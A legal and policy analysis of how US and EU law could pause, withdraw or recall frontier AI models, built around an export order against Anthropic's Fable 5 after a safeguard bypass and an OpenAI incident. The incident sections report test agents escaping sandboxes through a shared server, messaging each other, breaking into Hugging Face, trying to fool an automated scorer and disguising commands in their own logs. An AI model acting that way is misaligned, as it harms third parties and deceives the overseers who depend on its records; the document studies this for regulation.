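A law that required a pause would remove most of the competition problem, but no American law clearly lets the government order a developer to stop training a model. The government has come closer to controlling models already in use. In June 2026, the Commerce Department's use of export controls took Anthropic's two strongest models offline for 18 days.

A government might want to block a release, withdraw a model that people already use, or stop a developer from training a new one. Blocking a release takes away nothing that customers already have. Withdrawing a model disrupts businesses that depend on it, though the developer can restore access later. An order to stop training applies to work inside the company, often before anyone can show that the model is dangerous. Alaga and Schuett's scheme needs all three measures, but existing American powers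 to stop training are much weaker than those for the other two.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later it received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The law firm Mayer Brown explains in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality that quickly, so it shut off both models for everyone.

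The Commerce Department restricted foreign access to Fable 5, and Anthropic chose a worldwide shutdown as the only way to comply. A US official confirmed that the department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Reports that the government had the model withdrawn are therefore slightly wrong about the order, although the effect was the same. The department relied on its power over exports and has no general power to recall AI models.

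The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The two sides disagree about how serious this was. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, quotes David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, who said the technique enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after the company refused.

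Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all eight other models the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5. If those tests are right, the order makes little sense as a response to the report that prompted it, because people could get the same help from models the government left alone. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that applying the same standard to everyone would stop essentially all new frontier releases.

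The government published no danger or safety threshold. On 18 June four members of Congress, two from each party, asked who would decide whether access could return, and by what criteria. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they also asked whether Anthropic had received the evidence and a chance to fix the problem first.

Access was restored in stages. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* reports that on 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, as well as foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Anthropic meanwhile trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked more harmless coding requests. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and both models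 were available again the next day.

In return, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for future models, and report malicious activity. Spencer Fane notes that the department kept the right to restore the controls but set no criteria for doing so and offered no notice, hearing or appeal. Other developers noticed, and OpenAI limited its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the administration had approved, as Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*.

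### Is using a model an export?

Commerce relied on two provisions. One section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department tell a company that it needs a licence because an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia. The department does this through a private "is informed" letter, which takes effect at once. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the department had used such letters fairly regularly for chip sales to China, but never to cut off every foreign national in the world.

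The legal difficulty is that a customer who sends a prompt and reads the answer may not be receiving an export. Rozenshtein considers three things the department might control. A model's parameters fit export law best because they are the technology itself. But they stay on Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would mainly affect the company's foreign employees. Particular answers might count if they contain information needed for something the rules already cover, such as software for cyberattacks. The department restricted access to the running model, which is the most doubtful of the three.

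The department's past advice also makes its position harder to defend. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, its export office advised that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Those opinions were still on its website in June. In January, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, a bill that would be unnecessary if the law already covered it.

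The government's best reply is that access can leak the technology, because foreign developers can distil the model, as Anthropic has complained. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds by comparing distillation to recovering a program's source code from its object code, the form that computers run. A skilled engineer can sometimes do this, yet the rule that treats showing technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export doesn't cover object code.

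There is also a practical argument for the order. An export lawyer writing in Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* calls a fast, sweeping suspension the conservative choice, because officials can stop the possible export first and argue about the technical merits later. That seems a good defence of the first few days, but it is weaker for the second week, by which time the government should have been able to say what the danger was.

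Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. It sued on 23 June, arguing that the order went beyond the export statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) quotes its claim of "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm. The department lifted the controls a week later, so there was little left for a court to block.

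Officials have kept the option open. At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export office, said the letter had not needed a review by other departments. He added that companies now knew about the "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models", S&P Global (2026) reported.

Kessler was encouraging companies to use a voluntary scheme that Donald Trump had created ten days before the letter. Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, developers can give the government up to 30 days' early access to models with strong hacking abilities. Under one clause, nothing in the section on early access authorises mandatory licensing. Another clause preserves every power that agencies already have, so the June letter did not strictly contradict the order. But a company that fears a similar letter has a strong reason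 to volunteer.

The details of the scheme are hard to check. The White House finalised it in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Conner described it in *The Many Open Questions* (October 2026) as a de facto licensing system and wrote that outsiders still did not know which models it covered.

### Could other existing powers stop training?

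The Defense Production Act of 1950 comes closest to giving the president the power to order a pause. Besides allowing the voluntary agreements described earlier, it lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities to promote the national defence, although Congress has to keep renewing that part of the law. A president could try to assign chips to defensive security work, which would leave fewer for training.

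The nearest precedent is a 1942 order in which the War Production Board told nonessential gold mines to close so that their workers and equipment could go to more useful mines. Most stayed shut for nearly three years. But the board needed those resources elsewhere. A government seeking a pause would mainly want to stop the chips' current use, so a developer could fairly call an order allocating them a pretext. The president must also find that a material is scarce and essential to national defence before controlling its general distribution in the civilian market.

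The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president block dealings in property in which foreigners have an interest, after declaring an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. The Treasury already uses it to restrict some cloud services to Russia. But the Act exempts "informational materials", and in 2020 two federal judges blocked restrictions on TikTok partly because of that exemption. Legion argued that the exemption also applied to Fable 5. Even without the exemption, the Act would mostly not reach an American company training a model on its own chips in Texas.

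| Existing power | Block a release | Withdraw a deployed model | Stop training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Foreign users only, and legally doubtful for online access | The same; used in June 2026 | Could bar foreign researchers, but not American ones |
| Emergency economic powers | Foreign users only, with an exemption for information | The same | Very weak without a foreign interest |
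| Defense Production Act | Indirectly, by reassigning chips | Indirectly, by reassigning chips | Possible if defence needs the chips |

Export controls could still slow a training run a great deal by barring foreign researchers from working on it, because frontier companies employ many of them. Rozenshtein warns that this could backfire, since the barred researchers might include the people needed to fix the problem.

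### How would courts treat a pause order?

A developer would first argue that Congress never gave the government this power. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, because no statute allowed it. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court held that agencies need clear permission from Congress for decisions of vast economic and political importance. Stopping the country's largest AI companies from training new models would surely qualify.

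The government would answer that Congress wrote its national security laws broadly because it could not predict which technologies would become dangerous, and that judges should be slow to overrule officials who have seen classified evidence. This argument is much stronger for export controls than it was for Truman, who had no statute behind him. A court might well uphold a ban on sending a dangerous model's parameters abroad under an export control statute, but it would probably not accept the same statute as authority to halt training in California.

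A developer might also call the order arbitrary. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, agencies usually have to consider the relevant evidence and explain their decisions. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court overturned the Reagan administration's repeal of a car safety rule because the agency had not considered requiring airbags alone. Anthropic could have made a similar complaint about the eight other models. But Congress exempted export control decisions from that Act, including its provisions on judicial review, so a company challenging an export letter has to show that the letter exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution. This gives the government a large advantage and may be one reason to expect it to use such letters again.

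Other powers give the government less protection, as a different dispute with Anthropic showed. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk. Trump and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced that it could not work with the federal government or defence contractors, according to *Anthropic v. DoW Summary Judgment Order* (2026). In August Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic. The law firm Jones Walker describes three grounds, each sufficient alone: the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, had given it no notice or hearing, and had exceeded its statutory authority and acted arbitrarily. A narrower case about another Pentagon rule was still pending in Washington, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

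Lin's ruling concerned government contracts, and Anthropic could still sell its models to everyone else. But the ruling is a warning for anyone who wants a government to be able to order a pause. Hegseth publicly celebrated the June export order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models. Even a justified pause would be vulnerable in court if officials had spent the previous months attacking the company.

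### Are code and models protected speech?

Developers could argue that a model is a form of information, and that requiring official permission to share it is censorship. *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999) supports this argument and closely resembles the Fable 5 order. Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program he had written as a student, but export rules required a licence. A federal appeals panel held that the rules violated the First Amendment because officials had almost unlimited discretion and applicants had no prompt access to a court. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened the rules before the rehearing, so *Bernstein* is not binding precedent.

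The government would argue that it was regulating what the software does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court agreed that code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted the program's function. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a law that would ban an app with 170 million American users unless its Chinese owner sold it. A private letter from one official would be harder to defend than that law, which Congress passed after long debate.

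The three acts again differ in how directly they raise a speech claim. Blocking the release of an open-weight model raises the most direct one, because the release is itself publication. Training looks more like conduct, since a developer running calculations on its own machines is not yet communicating with anyone. The developer could argue that the government can't suppress speech by restricting what is needed to produce it, citing *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota* (1983), in which the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on newspapers' paper and ink. But this argument seems weak against a rule triggered by a failed weapons test, because the rule's purpose is unrelated to anyone's opinions.

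The ban on publishing related research may be the hardest part of Alaga and Schuett's scheme to impose by law. In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), a judge stopped a magazine from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, but the government abandoned the case after others published similar material. A research paper about a better training method is less directly connected to a weapon than that article was.

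### Would the government have to pay?

The Fifth Amendment requires compensation when the government takes private property. If officials seized a model's parameters, they would probably owe its developer money. A pause would leave the developer owning everything it had before, and the precedents on such restrictions favour the government. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958), the owners of gold mines that the government had ordered closed received no compensation. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking.

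When no automatic rule applies, courts consider the owner's loss, what the owner could reasonably have expected, and the nature of the government's action. Developers have a better argument than landowners, because land around a lake is still valuable after 32 months and an AI model is not. Suppose a model would earn revenue evenly for one year before a better one replaced it. A 90-day pause would cost the developer about a quarter of that revenue, and a one-year pause all of it. The Supreme Court has upheld land-use rules that cut a property's value by about 75%, so a short pause would probably require no compensation. A pause that outlasted the model's commercial life would be a much closer case.

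A company that wins such a claim receives money afterwards, so the claim would rarely stop a pause. The possible cost might still make officials hesitate to order one.

### What Congress might allow

Anthropic has proposed letting a court decide. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* describes a draft bill that the company circulated in October. Under the bill, the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model that posed an imminent threat of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control. No other official could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use.

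This would give developers the hearing that Anthropic didn't get in June. The requirement that a threat be imminent is more of a problem, because a dangerous capability evaluation can show that a model would help someone make a weapon, but not that anyone is about to try. Read strictly, the bill might not allow a pause after the kind of test result that Alaga and Schuett had in mind. It would also regulate a company by a standard that the company itself drafted.

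The House FRONTIER Act, introduced by Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models, and senators from both parties have drafted their own bill. In September, the White House instead signed a one-page accord with six AI companies, which promised internal controls and outside audits, and Trump called the approach "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

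The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, goes much further but has not become law. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Unlike the other bills, it plainly covers training, so it would settle whether the government has statutory authority to order a pause.

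The main difficulty with the Sanders bill is its definitions, which Reason magazine criticized in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). A ban on superintelligence alone might apply only after someone had built it, which is too late, so the bill has to include earlier warning signs. But current models already show many plausible ones. If speeding up AI research counted as a warning sign, for example, Anthropic's announcement in November that it had met its own threshold for such acceleration might amount to admitting a violation. A narrower list would cover fewer existing products but give less warning.

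The word "superintelligence" has also become less useful. On the day of the accord, Trump told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in their communications. His order excludes statutes, so it would not change what the bill bans, but it won't help the public understand the debate. In November, Casar named a narrower goal for the next Congress, a ban on recursive self-improvement. That ban would be easier to justify, but legislators would have to decide whether it covers ordinary coding help, as they would with Amodei's waiting period.

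### Could states act instead?

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, and by July legislators had introduced more than 1,800 AI bills in 46 states, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026). The Trump administration wants to limit state AI laws. A president can't cancel a state law by executive order, so the Justice Department has gone to court, joining a lawsuit by Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. Congress could override state laws directly. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) describes a bipartisan draft that would temporarily override some of them, and Anthropic's draft would override some state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

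The case for a single federal rule is stronger for pauses than for disclosure. A company can file different reports in different states, but it can't both continue and stop the same training run. Judging a weapons risk may also require classified information that states don't have. However, many Democrats object to removing state rules while Congress has put little in their place. In the United States, only states have passed laws aimed specifically at frontier developers.

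States may be able to restrict the release of AI models developed elsewhere. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all of that pork came from other states. By analogy, California could perhaps bar the sale of a model that failed a safety test. A California order controlling training in Texas would be much harder to defend.

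A state can also sue after something goes wrong. On 16 November California sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face, claiming that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). A state can bring such a case without a new pause law, and can rely on what the agents did instead of a forecast.

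The weakness of a lawsuit is that it comes late. California filed about four months after the attack, and OpenAI has since released a new generation of models. A judge can order a company to stop dangerous conduct before a trial ends, but only after seeing enough evidence to justify the order. A lawsuit can compensate the victims of a cyberattack with limited damage and deter further careless tests, but it would be little use after an engineered pandemic.

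### The European Commission's power to recall a model

The European Union has the kind of statute that the United States lacks. Article 93 of the AI Act lets the European Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, where necessary and appropriate. The Commission can also require a provider to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models.

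This power has been in force since 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. The rules began to apply in August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line.

The Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and a scientific panel can alert it to dangers. Before requesting measures, the Commission may hold a "structured dialogue" in which the provider can offer commitments, and it can make those commitments binding. Although the Act uses the word "request", a provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provider can challenge the decision in the EU's courts, but the measure normally stays in effect while they consider the case.

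The Commission would struggle to use Article 93 to pause training. The Act generally does not apply to research and development before a model reaches the market, and an American developer could leave Europe and keep training. Recalling an open-weight model would stop only the companies and users willing to comply.

### How the FDA stops a clinical trial

American drug regulators can stop work before a product exists, so their powers are a better model for a pause than an ordinary product recall. A company must apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it tests a new drug on people, and may begin after 30 days unless the agency objects. The FDA can also impose a clinical hold at any point, by telephone if necessary, to prevent a trial from starting or stop the company from giving the drug to more people.

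| | FDA clinical hold | Export letter on Fable 5 | Article 93 of the EU's AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Unreasonable risk to participants, or too little information to judge the risk | Risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence; no published test | Breach of the Act's duties, or serious concern about systemic risk |
| Who decides | FDA medical reviewers | Commerce secretary | European Commission |
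| Explanation and appeal | Written reasons within 30 days; appeal within the FDA | No public evidence and no appeal procedure | Usually dialogue first; appeal to the EU's courts |
| Restart | Company answers each problem, and the FDA replies within 30 days | Private negotiation | Provider satisfies the Commission |

The FDA can impose a hold because it has too little information to assess the risk, without proving that the drug is dangerous. That rule would suit frontier AI well, since evaluations are much better at finding a capability than at ruling one out. If a company's tests were too weak to support a conclusion, the regulator could keep the work on hold until the company produced better ones.

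The FDA has also imposed something very close to a coordinated pause. In January 2003 it learned that a second child in a French gene therapy trial had developed an illness like leukaemia. It halted 27 American trials that used the same general method, inserting genes into blood stem cells with a retrovirus, even though they treated different diseases. It later let trials resume case by case, with more attention to patients who had no good alternative. The FDA could identify similar trials more easily than an AI regulator could identify similar systems, because every company had already told it which virus and cells it was using.

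The FDA's power depends on a rule that nobody may test an unapproved drug on people without its permission. AI developers need no permission to train a model, so a regulator would have to discover a training run before stopping it. Congress could change this by requiring developers to notify a regulator before the largest training runs and wait a short time for objections. A 30-day wait would probably cost a company less than the 18 days Anthropic lost in June, because the company could plan for it and no customer would yet depend on the model.

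## How would regulators and rivals learn of a dangerous finding?

No American agency keeps a list of frontier models comparable to the FDA's records of clinical trials, and a developer that makes a dangerous finding can usually keep it private. For a coordinated pause to work, news of the finding has to get from the employee who first sees the danger to every other developer with a similar model.

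| Step | Who needs to know | Current US deadline | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee sees a worrying result | Someone who can stop the work | None | Staff treat it as a technical fault |
| The company confirms the result | A regulator or shared auditor | 15 days in California, for a short list of incidents | The company decides the result is not on the list |
| The regulator or auditor checks it | Other frontier developers | None | The regulator has no clear power to tell them |
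| Other developers test their own models | The regulator or auditor, then everyone in the scheme | None | A developer decides that its model is different |

A warning has to help other developers find the same danger without helping anyone reproduce it. For example, it might state that a model of a certain size, with its safeguards off, escaped from a sandbox through a shared software server in 12 of 50 attempts, and name the test so that other developers could start running it the same day. The warning should leave out training methods and the attack code, at least until the server's maker has fixed the flaw. It should also leave out prices and launch dates, which are risky to share under competition law.

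### How OpenAI missed its own warnings

The July break-in at Hugging Face is a well-documented case in which news of a dangerous finding spread too slowly. OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws, and had turned off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. It ran the agents in sandboxes that were meant to be isolated from the internet. But the agents could download software through an internal server called Artifactory, and they learned to use that server to leave each other messages and then to get online.

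OpenAI published a timeline in its technical report on the incident in August.

| Date | What happened | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through Artifactory | Around this time, an internal team sees agents exchanging messages and getting online |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and responders trace it to agents using Artifactory to exchange messages and move through the network | On-call staff, who advise that the test need not stop |
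| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that someone has taken administrator control of Artifactory | Incident responders, but the leaders in charge of incident response don't realise that the agents are cooperating |
| 6 July | OpenAI reports the software flaw | JFrog, the maker of Artifactory |
| 7–8 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests, and agents get back online | Apparently nobody at OpenAI |
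| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which stops the intrusion itself |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | The public, but not who was behind it |
| 20 July | OpenAI links the attack to its own agents | Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | Everyone else |

On-call staff knew on 27 June that agents were exchanging messages and moving through the network. OpenAI told Hugging Face 23 days later that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI accepts that it could have responded sooner to some early signals. It also notes that new kinds of agent behaviour don't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident.

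News of the software flaw travelled much faster. Responders found the compromised server on 5 July and OpenAI told JFrog the next day, probably because the software industry has an established routine for reporting flaws to the company that can fix them. No similar routine existed for reporting that agents had begun to cooperate against the rules, although any developer running thousands of agents would have wanted to know.

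On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the internal research model behind most of the attack, and of models derived from it. This was close to the individual pause in Alaga and Schuett's scheme, but rivals had no duty to check their own models in response. Anthropic and Meta still disclosed similar breakouts days after OpenAI's announcement, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The announcement may have prompted them to search their records or to publish what they already knew.

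### What outside investigators could see

OpenAI let three researchers spend a total of six days at its offices studying the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they aimed to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it.

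The agents also looked for ways to change the records of their own actions. In about 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated, an agent disguised at least one command as another. All the cases they saw were small, but they are a serious problem for incident reporting because an honest company that relies on such records could send a regulator a false account.

The investigation revealed much less about how OpenAI had handled the warnings. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July and excluded its own response. The company could also redact anything not already public, though Wijk and colleagues said it had removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redactions noted in their report. They had too many transcripts to read themselves, so they used AI models for much of the analysis. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went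 rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, Wijk called this analysis "very credulous" because the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed it.

### Did any law require a report?

No AI law clearly required OpenAI to report the attack. On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told legislators that it "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, Mission Local reports. The law's text, which is available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

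- Someone steals, changes or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's parameters, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk leads to actual harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to produce it does not count.

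Because the attack injured nobody and caused limited damage, only the rule on deception could have applied. In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) argued in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the agents might simply have used every available means to finish their task. They thought a materially higher catastrophic risk would be even harder to show.

The evidence of deception became stronger after Snow's statement, when Wijk and colleagues published findings about disguised commands. Lawyers could still argue over whether the agents were deceiving OpenAI or only trying to fool an automated scorer. But a company shouldn't need to settle that before it files a report, because, as Arnold and Llerena point out, reporting is meant to produce the information people need to judge the risk.

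California's legislators chose this narrow definition. Their changes to address opponents' concerns included limiting some types of incident to those that cause actual harm and cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. OpenAI opposed the bill but has since called for a stronger SB 53.

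### Three laws compared

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses California's definition of an incident but gives developers 72 hours to report (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The duty to report begins when a developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred (New York State Senate, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*). The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving the most capable models, and a voluntary code of practice adds specific deadlines. The New York fines in the table come from eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing*, which reported them when the governor announced the law.

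| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | The four kinds of incident above | The same | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of fundamental rights. The code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm, and 5 for a cybersecurity breach |
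| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable public safety authority if the danger is imminent | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Failed evaluation before any harm | No | No | No |
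| Near miss | Only some cases of deception | Only some cases of deception | Generally no |

The EU's code, which OpenAI has signed, comes closest to covering the July attack. If the code applied, OpenAI had to report the attack within five days of 20 July, when it learned that its models were probably involved. But the Act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, and an internal research model did most of the damage. OpenAI may still have had to report the attack, because GPT-5.6 Sol, which it also sold to customers, played a smaller part.

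None of these laws would make a developer promptly report a failed dangerous capability evaluation. Developers must summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, but by then rivals have lost the chance to pause before release. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI voluntarily announced in August that its upcoming model Astra had reached a critical safety threshold for cyberattacks. It also said it had paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security.

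Deadlines also matter because these events moved quickly. If a law had required OpenAI to report the 27 June alert, California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 12 July, in the middle of the attack. The EU code's five-day deadline would have fallen on 2 July, and New York's 72-hour deadline on 30 June, eight days before the agents got back online. An early report would have helped only if someone at the agency had understood it and persuaded OpenAI to stop the test.

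The American fines are too small to deter a company that wants to stay silent. If reporting a finding would lead to a pause costing $200 million, a company would save $199 million by staying silent, even if it were certain to be fined $1 million. Under the EU's rules, a company with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million.

### What should developers have to report?

Arnold and Llerena want companies to report events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in areas such as biology and hacking, or expose safety and security failures. They also want agencies to be able to update the list of reportable events and investigate serious cases. Their criteria would have covered the June alert and would probably cover many failed evaluations.

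A broad reporting duty could overwhelm a small agency. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes a state complaint alleging that OpenAI told California's attorney general it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Several large developers could easily file hundreds of reports a year.

Two levels of reporting would keep the workload manageable. A developer could send a one-page notice within 24 hours if a model fails a dangerous capability evaluation, gets out of its test environment or gains access to another organisation's systems. It could report less serious events in a monthly list. Arnold and Llerena similarly suggest a simple notice first, with details after the company has dealt with the emergency.

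For a pause, the notice would need to include more than current laws require. A report under SB 53 or the RAISE Act must give the date of the event, why it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* lists the same four items for New York. The agency would also need to know which model was involved, where else it was running, whether the danger was continuing, and how another developer could test for it.

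### From the regulator to other developers

Even a perfect incident report to California might never reach rival developers. SB 53 lets the state pass these reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but it doesn't list other developers as recipients. The state must also publish anonymised summaries every year from 2027. These may help legislators, but yearly publication is far too slow to start a pause.

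Members of the Frontier Model Forum have a more direct channel. In March 2025 they agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier AI. The agreement makes it easier for competitors to warn each other, but it doesn't oblige anyone to stop work, and developers outside the forum may not hear the warnings.

Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, promising to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the call sets no deadlines or common risk limits. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google, Meta, the United States and China did not. The signatories could make the promise more useful by agreeing on a standard message and a contact in each organisation who is available at any hour.

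An AI incident hotline between Washington and Beijing would have a different purpose, which is to stop either government from mistaking runaway agents for a deliberate attack by the other. OpenAI didn't tell Hugging Face about its agents' likely role until a week after the attack ended. If the agents had broken into a Chinese state bank instead, a week might have been long enough for China to retaliate.

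Hotlines also fail when one side refuses to talk. In February 2023, after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary. Regular test calls and a written list of incidents that require a message would make a hotline harder to ignore. A hotline would probably work better for attacks in progress than for evaluation results, which either government might treat as a military secret.

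### Employees who want to warn someone

If a company keeps a finding to itself, an employee may be the only person who can tell the authorities. SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or suitable people inside the company. If an employee sues and shows that a report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report.

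The law protects only the few employees whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This might include the on-call staff who handled the June alert, but an engineer who noticed the agents' messages while fixing a server might not qualify. Legislators also removed contractors from the bill. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that critics think late amendments like these weakened the law's safeguards.

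Whistleblower laws also may not protect employees who report near misses. To be protected, an employee who had objected to the decision of 27 June would have needed reasonable cause to believe that OpenAI was creating a catastrophic risk or breaking the law. California's general whistleblower law covers other employees too, but it mainly protects reports of legal violations. If a company has no duty to report near misses, failing to report one is not a violation. A broader reporting duty would therefore protect more whistleblowers.

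SB 53 doesn't protect an employee who warns a rival company, a journalist or an outside auditor. Protecting every disclosure to a competitor would be risky, because an employee could use a safety concern as cover for selling trade secrets. A mutual auditor seems a much better recipient, since it could check the warning and pass on only what other developers need.

Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, provide updates at least monthly to the person who reported, and tell senior officers and directors about reports each quarter. This schedule may be adequate for concerns about a company's general practices, but it may be too slow for an incident like the attack on Hugging Face, which the agents finished five days after getting back online.

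The EU protects a wider group. From August 2026, its whistleblower directive covers employees, contractors, job applicants and suppliers' workers who report violations of the AI Act. The European AI Office also runs an encrypted channel where people can report anonymously and receive replies.

### Outsiders who find a danger

Under SB 53, any member of the public can report an incident to the state, but the law gives outside researchers no special protection. Someone who deliberately gets past a model's safeguards may break the company's terms of service, lose their account or face a lawsuit. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that companies promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts if they act in good faith and follow rules for responsible disclosure.

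An agency that receives a report from a protected outsider should still try to reproduce the result on several models before treating one of them as uniquely dangerous. According to Anthropic, eight other models could produce the demonstration that led to the Fable 5 order.

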